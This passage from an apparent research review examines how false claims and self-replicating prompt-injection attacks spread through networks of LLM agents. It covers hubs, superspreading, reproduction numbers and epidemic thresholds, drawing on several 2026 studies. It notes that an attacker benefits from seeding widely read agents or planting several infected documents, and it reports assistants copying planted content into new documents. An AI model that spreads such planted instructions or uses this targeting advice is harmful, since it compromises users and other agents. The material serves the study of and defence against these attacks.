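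Passaro and colleagues measured the critical share only at 10,000 agents, so their results don't show how it changes with population size. The rule about channel ends allows a rough estimate. In a very large network with exponent 2.5 and no limit on the size of hubs, the best-connected fraction f of the agents holds about f^(1/3) of all channel ends. If an attacker still needed 16% of the channel ends, it would have to control 0.16³, or about 0.4%, of the agents, which is 400,000 in a population of 100 million. As the network grew, the critical share would therefore fall from 2.6% to about 0.4% and level off, while the epidemic threshold would keep falling towards zero.

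### Cascades with live model calls

The naming-game agents never learn how many contacts they have. An agent on a social platform often does, and this changes its behaviour. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) places 1,000 agents running Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on three kinds of network. Each prompt told the agent to maximise engagement, showed it a political post, and stated how many of the accounts it followed supported the post. The agent decided whether to share the post, and decided again whenever more of its contacts shared it. Every decision came from a call to the model. A cascade counted as global if it reached at least half the agents.

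A global cascade generally needed a smaller random seed on the network with hubs than on a random network with a similar average number of contacts. Depending on the post, the seed was between 5.6% and 14.7% of the agents on the network with hubs and between 5.9% and 20.6% on the random one. The exception was a post about gun rights, which needed its smallest seed on a sparse network where agents had two contacts on average. When one of an agent's three contacts shared this post, the agent passed it on 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other posts, so the post hardly needed hubs to spread.

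The researchers also measured how an agent's decision depends on its number of contacts, using 200 calls per combination. The table shows when sharing became more likely than not.

| Contacts | Share of contacts needed | Number of contacts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6 or 7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | about 9 to 15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | about 12 to 18 |

This rule differs from the two discussed earlier for claims that need several sources, which set the threshold at a fixed fraction or a fixed number of contacts. A hub with 152 contacts has nearly eight times as many as an agent with 20, but it needs to see only about two or three times as many of them share to reach its tipping point. If the early sharers are scattered evenly, the hub therefore tends to reach that point first.

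A forecast that ignores this effect can be badly wrong. When Baumann and Starnini averaged the response over all numbers of contacts, they forecast that three of the posts would take off from a very small seed on the network with hubs, which didn't happen with live agents. Using the response measured separately for each number of contacts, they predicted the live cascades closely. The effect can't occur in the naming game because the agents' prompts never mention contacts, but it could influence a deployed agent that sees how many peers support a claim. Baumann and Starnini tested only one model and one network size. They always chose the seeds at random, so their study doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by starting from the hubs.

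### A reproduction number for false claims

R in the forum calculation is the reproduction number used in epidemiology. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, estimated R for false claims among six agents, two on each of GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The agents answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds under attack, with 100 runs of each set-up.

| Topology | Reproduction number | Share of claims that were false | Growth in false claims, first to last round |
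|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.86 | 9.1% | × 1.18 |
| Fully connected | 1.13 | 12.6% | × 1.37 |
| Scale-free | 1.21 | 13.9% | × 1.45 |

By these figures, false claims die out in the ring and keep spreading in the other two. Jamshidi calculates the reproduction number from modelled probabilities, not from a count of misled agents. The probability that agent i adopts a claim from agent j is an S-shaped function of the source's confidence, the disagreement between the two agents and a term for the structure of the network. The reproduction number is the sum of these probabilities over all pairs, divided by the number of agents.

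That average leaves out the main reason hubs matter in epidemic theory. Two networks with the same number of channels and the same adoption probabilities would get the same value, even if one had a large hub and the other had none. A hub can affect the average only through the adoption probabilities, which depend partly on the structural term. Part of the difference between the topologies may therefore come from an assumption of the model.

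The values are also hard to reconcile with other results in the paper. A value below 1 should mean that false claims fade, yet false claims grew by 18% in the ring. A single agent has a value of 0.34, even though it has no other agents to infect. The paper lists the attack-free system at 0.34 in one place and 0.04 in another.

Jamshidi gives no margin of error for the three reproduction numbers, but does give one for the growth in false claims, which was 0.27 higher in the scale-free network than in the ring (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.35). This is reasonable evidence that false claims grew more in the network with a hub than in the ring. The gap between the scale-free and fully connected networks is much smaller and is reported without a confidence interval. Six agents are also too few to produce a heavy-tailed degree distribution.

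Jamshidi also varied the number of agents, and the reproduction number rose from 0.89 with three agents to 1.31 with 12. A larger group usually gives each agent more others to read, which raises a reproduction number summed over pairs even without hubs, so this rise alone doesn't show that the threshold falls with size.

### Superspreading through shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* provides some of the best evidence on hubs because it traces who infected whom. Its main results come from small groups, but it also simulated three workplaces or social circles of 30 people each, whose assistants read and wrote documents for up to 60 time steps. Three documents carried the self-replicating prompt at the start, and an outside service restored its wording whenever an infected assistant used it. Four models each ran in all three settings, for a total of 12 runs.

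The prompt reached between 60% and 100% of the assistants. Of the 318 infected assistants, 53% infected no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions, a pattern epidemiologists call superspreading. The three largest spreaders directly infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each was the most-read agent in its run.

The dispersion parameter D describes how much infected agents differ in the number of others they infect. If they infect R others on average, the variance is R + R²/D under the usual model, the negative binomial distribution. A large D means the differences are no greater than chance would produce, and a D below 1 means most agents infect few or none while some infect many. The next table shows how D affects an outbreak that starts from a single agent, assuming R = 1.5 and an unlimited supply of uninfected agents.

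| Dispersion D | Infected agents that infect nobody | Chance that the outbreak takes off |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 22% | 58% |
| 1 | 40% | 33% |
| 0.37 | 55% | 19% |

With strong superspreading, most single introductions die out because they never reach an agent with many readers, but those that do can spread very quickly. An attacker therefore benefits from starting with a widely read agent or, if it can't choose its first victim, from planting several documents.

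Dispersion was 0.37 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.18 for GPT-OSS-120B and above 1,000 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Estimates for SARS and COVID-19 are roughly between 0.1 and 0.6. Luna's assistants had the same people, tasks and starting documents as the other models' assistants, but none infected more than three other assistants. In the study's smaller groups, Luna copied the planted content into new documents about half as often as GPT-OSS and DeepSeek did. A widely read agent probably becomes a superspreader only if its model reliably passes on the planted content.

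Well-connected assistants, whose messages many others read, were infected about as often as the rest. Among assistants with at least five turns, the prompt eventually infected 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others. The well-connected ones tended to be infected earlier, mostly because the schedule gave them earlier turns.

Assistants infected early tend to infect more others, because their documents can keep infecting readers long after they are written. In one DeepSeek run, an assistant wrote an infected document at step 5. The document directly infected 14 readers over the next 41 steps, and those readers and the assistants they infected made up 22 of the run's 30 infections. An assistant infected near the end has less time to write anything, and most of its readers already have the prompt. Timing explains only part of the inequality in transmissions, since even among assistants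 infected by step 30, 43% infected nobody and the top 20% caused 62% of the transmissions.

These estimates are based on three runs per model, and the researchers inferred each infection's source mainly from the order in which assistants read documents. A single assistant can change the results a lot. For infections in the first 15 steps, the reproduction number was 1.32 for Luna and 2.12 for Kimi, the highest of the four models. Kimi's value covers 25 assistants, one of which infected 19 others. Without that assistant, the value would be about 1.4.

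In the study's smaller groups, which had three to 12 assistants, measures such as the average number of sharing partners didn't predict how far the prompt spread. Pooled over the models, their correlations with the infected share were between −0.05 and 0.07. A defender may therefore learn more from knowing which documents are read most than from knowing the network's overall shape.

### Whether the threshold falls with size

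None of these experiments tests the same agents in heavy-tailed networks of different sizes to find the transmission strength at which outbreaks start to last. The closest recent work, *AgentWorm* (2026), doesn't do this either. It uses success rates measured on agents to project how a self-replicating attack would spread, but assumes that every agent has the same average number of contacts. With five contacts per cycle and 5% of infections cleaned up each cycle, it estimates a reproduction number between 21 and 32, which is so far above the threshold that hubs would hardly affect whether the attack spreads.

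*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) simulates contagion among 32 nodes that all have the same degree, so none is a hub. In one set of runs, raising the degree from 16 to 30 increased the calculated reproduction number from 0.64 to 1.20 and the probability of an outbreak of at least seven nodes from 4.6% to 19.6%. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) includes a scale-free network, which has hubs. It finds that a forecast that tracks only the overall infected share is accurate for a fully connected group but fails near the epidemic threshold on the scale-free network. Neither simulation calls a language model, and the second paper states that its epidemic checks validate its method, not its claims about language models.

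A direct test would need a wide range of population sizes, such as 1,000 and 16,000 agents, because at an exponent of 2.5 the threshold only halves when the population grows 16-fold. Calling a model for every contact in the larger network would be expensive. Baumann and Starnini's results suggest that researchers could instead measure each model's response once for every number of contacts, simulate the larger network from those measurements, and use live agents only to check the smaller one.
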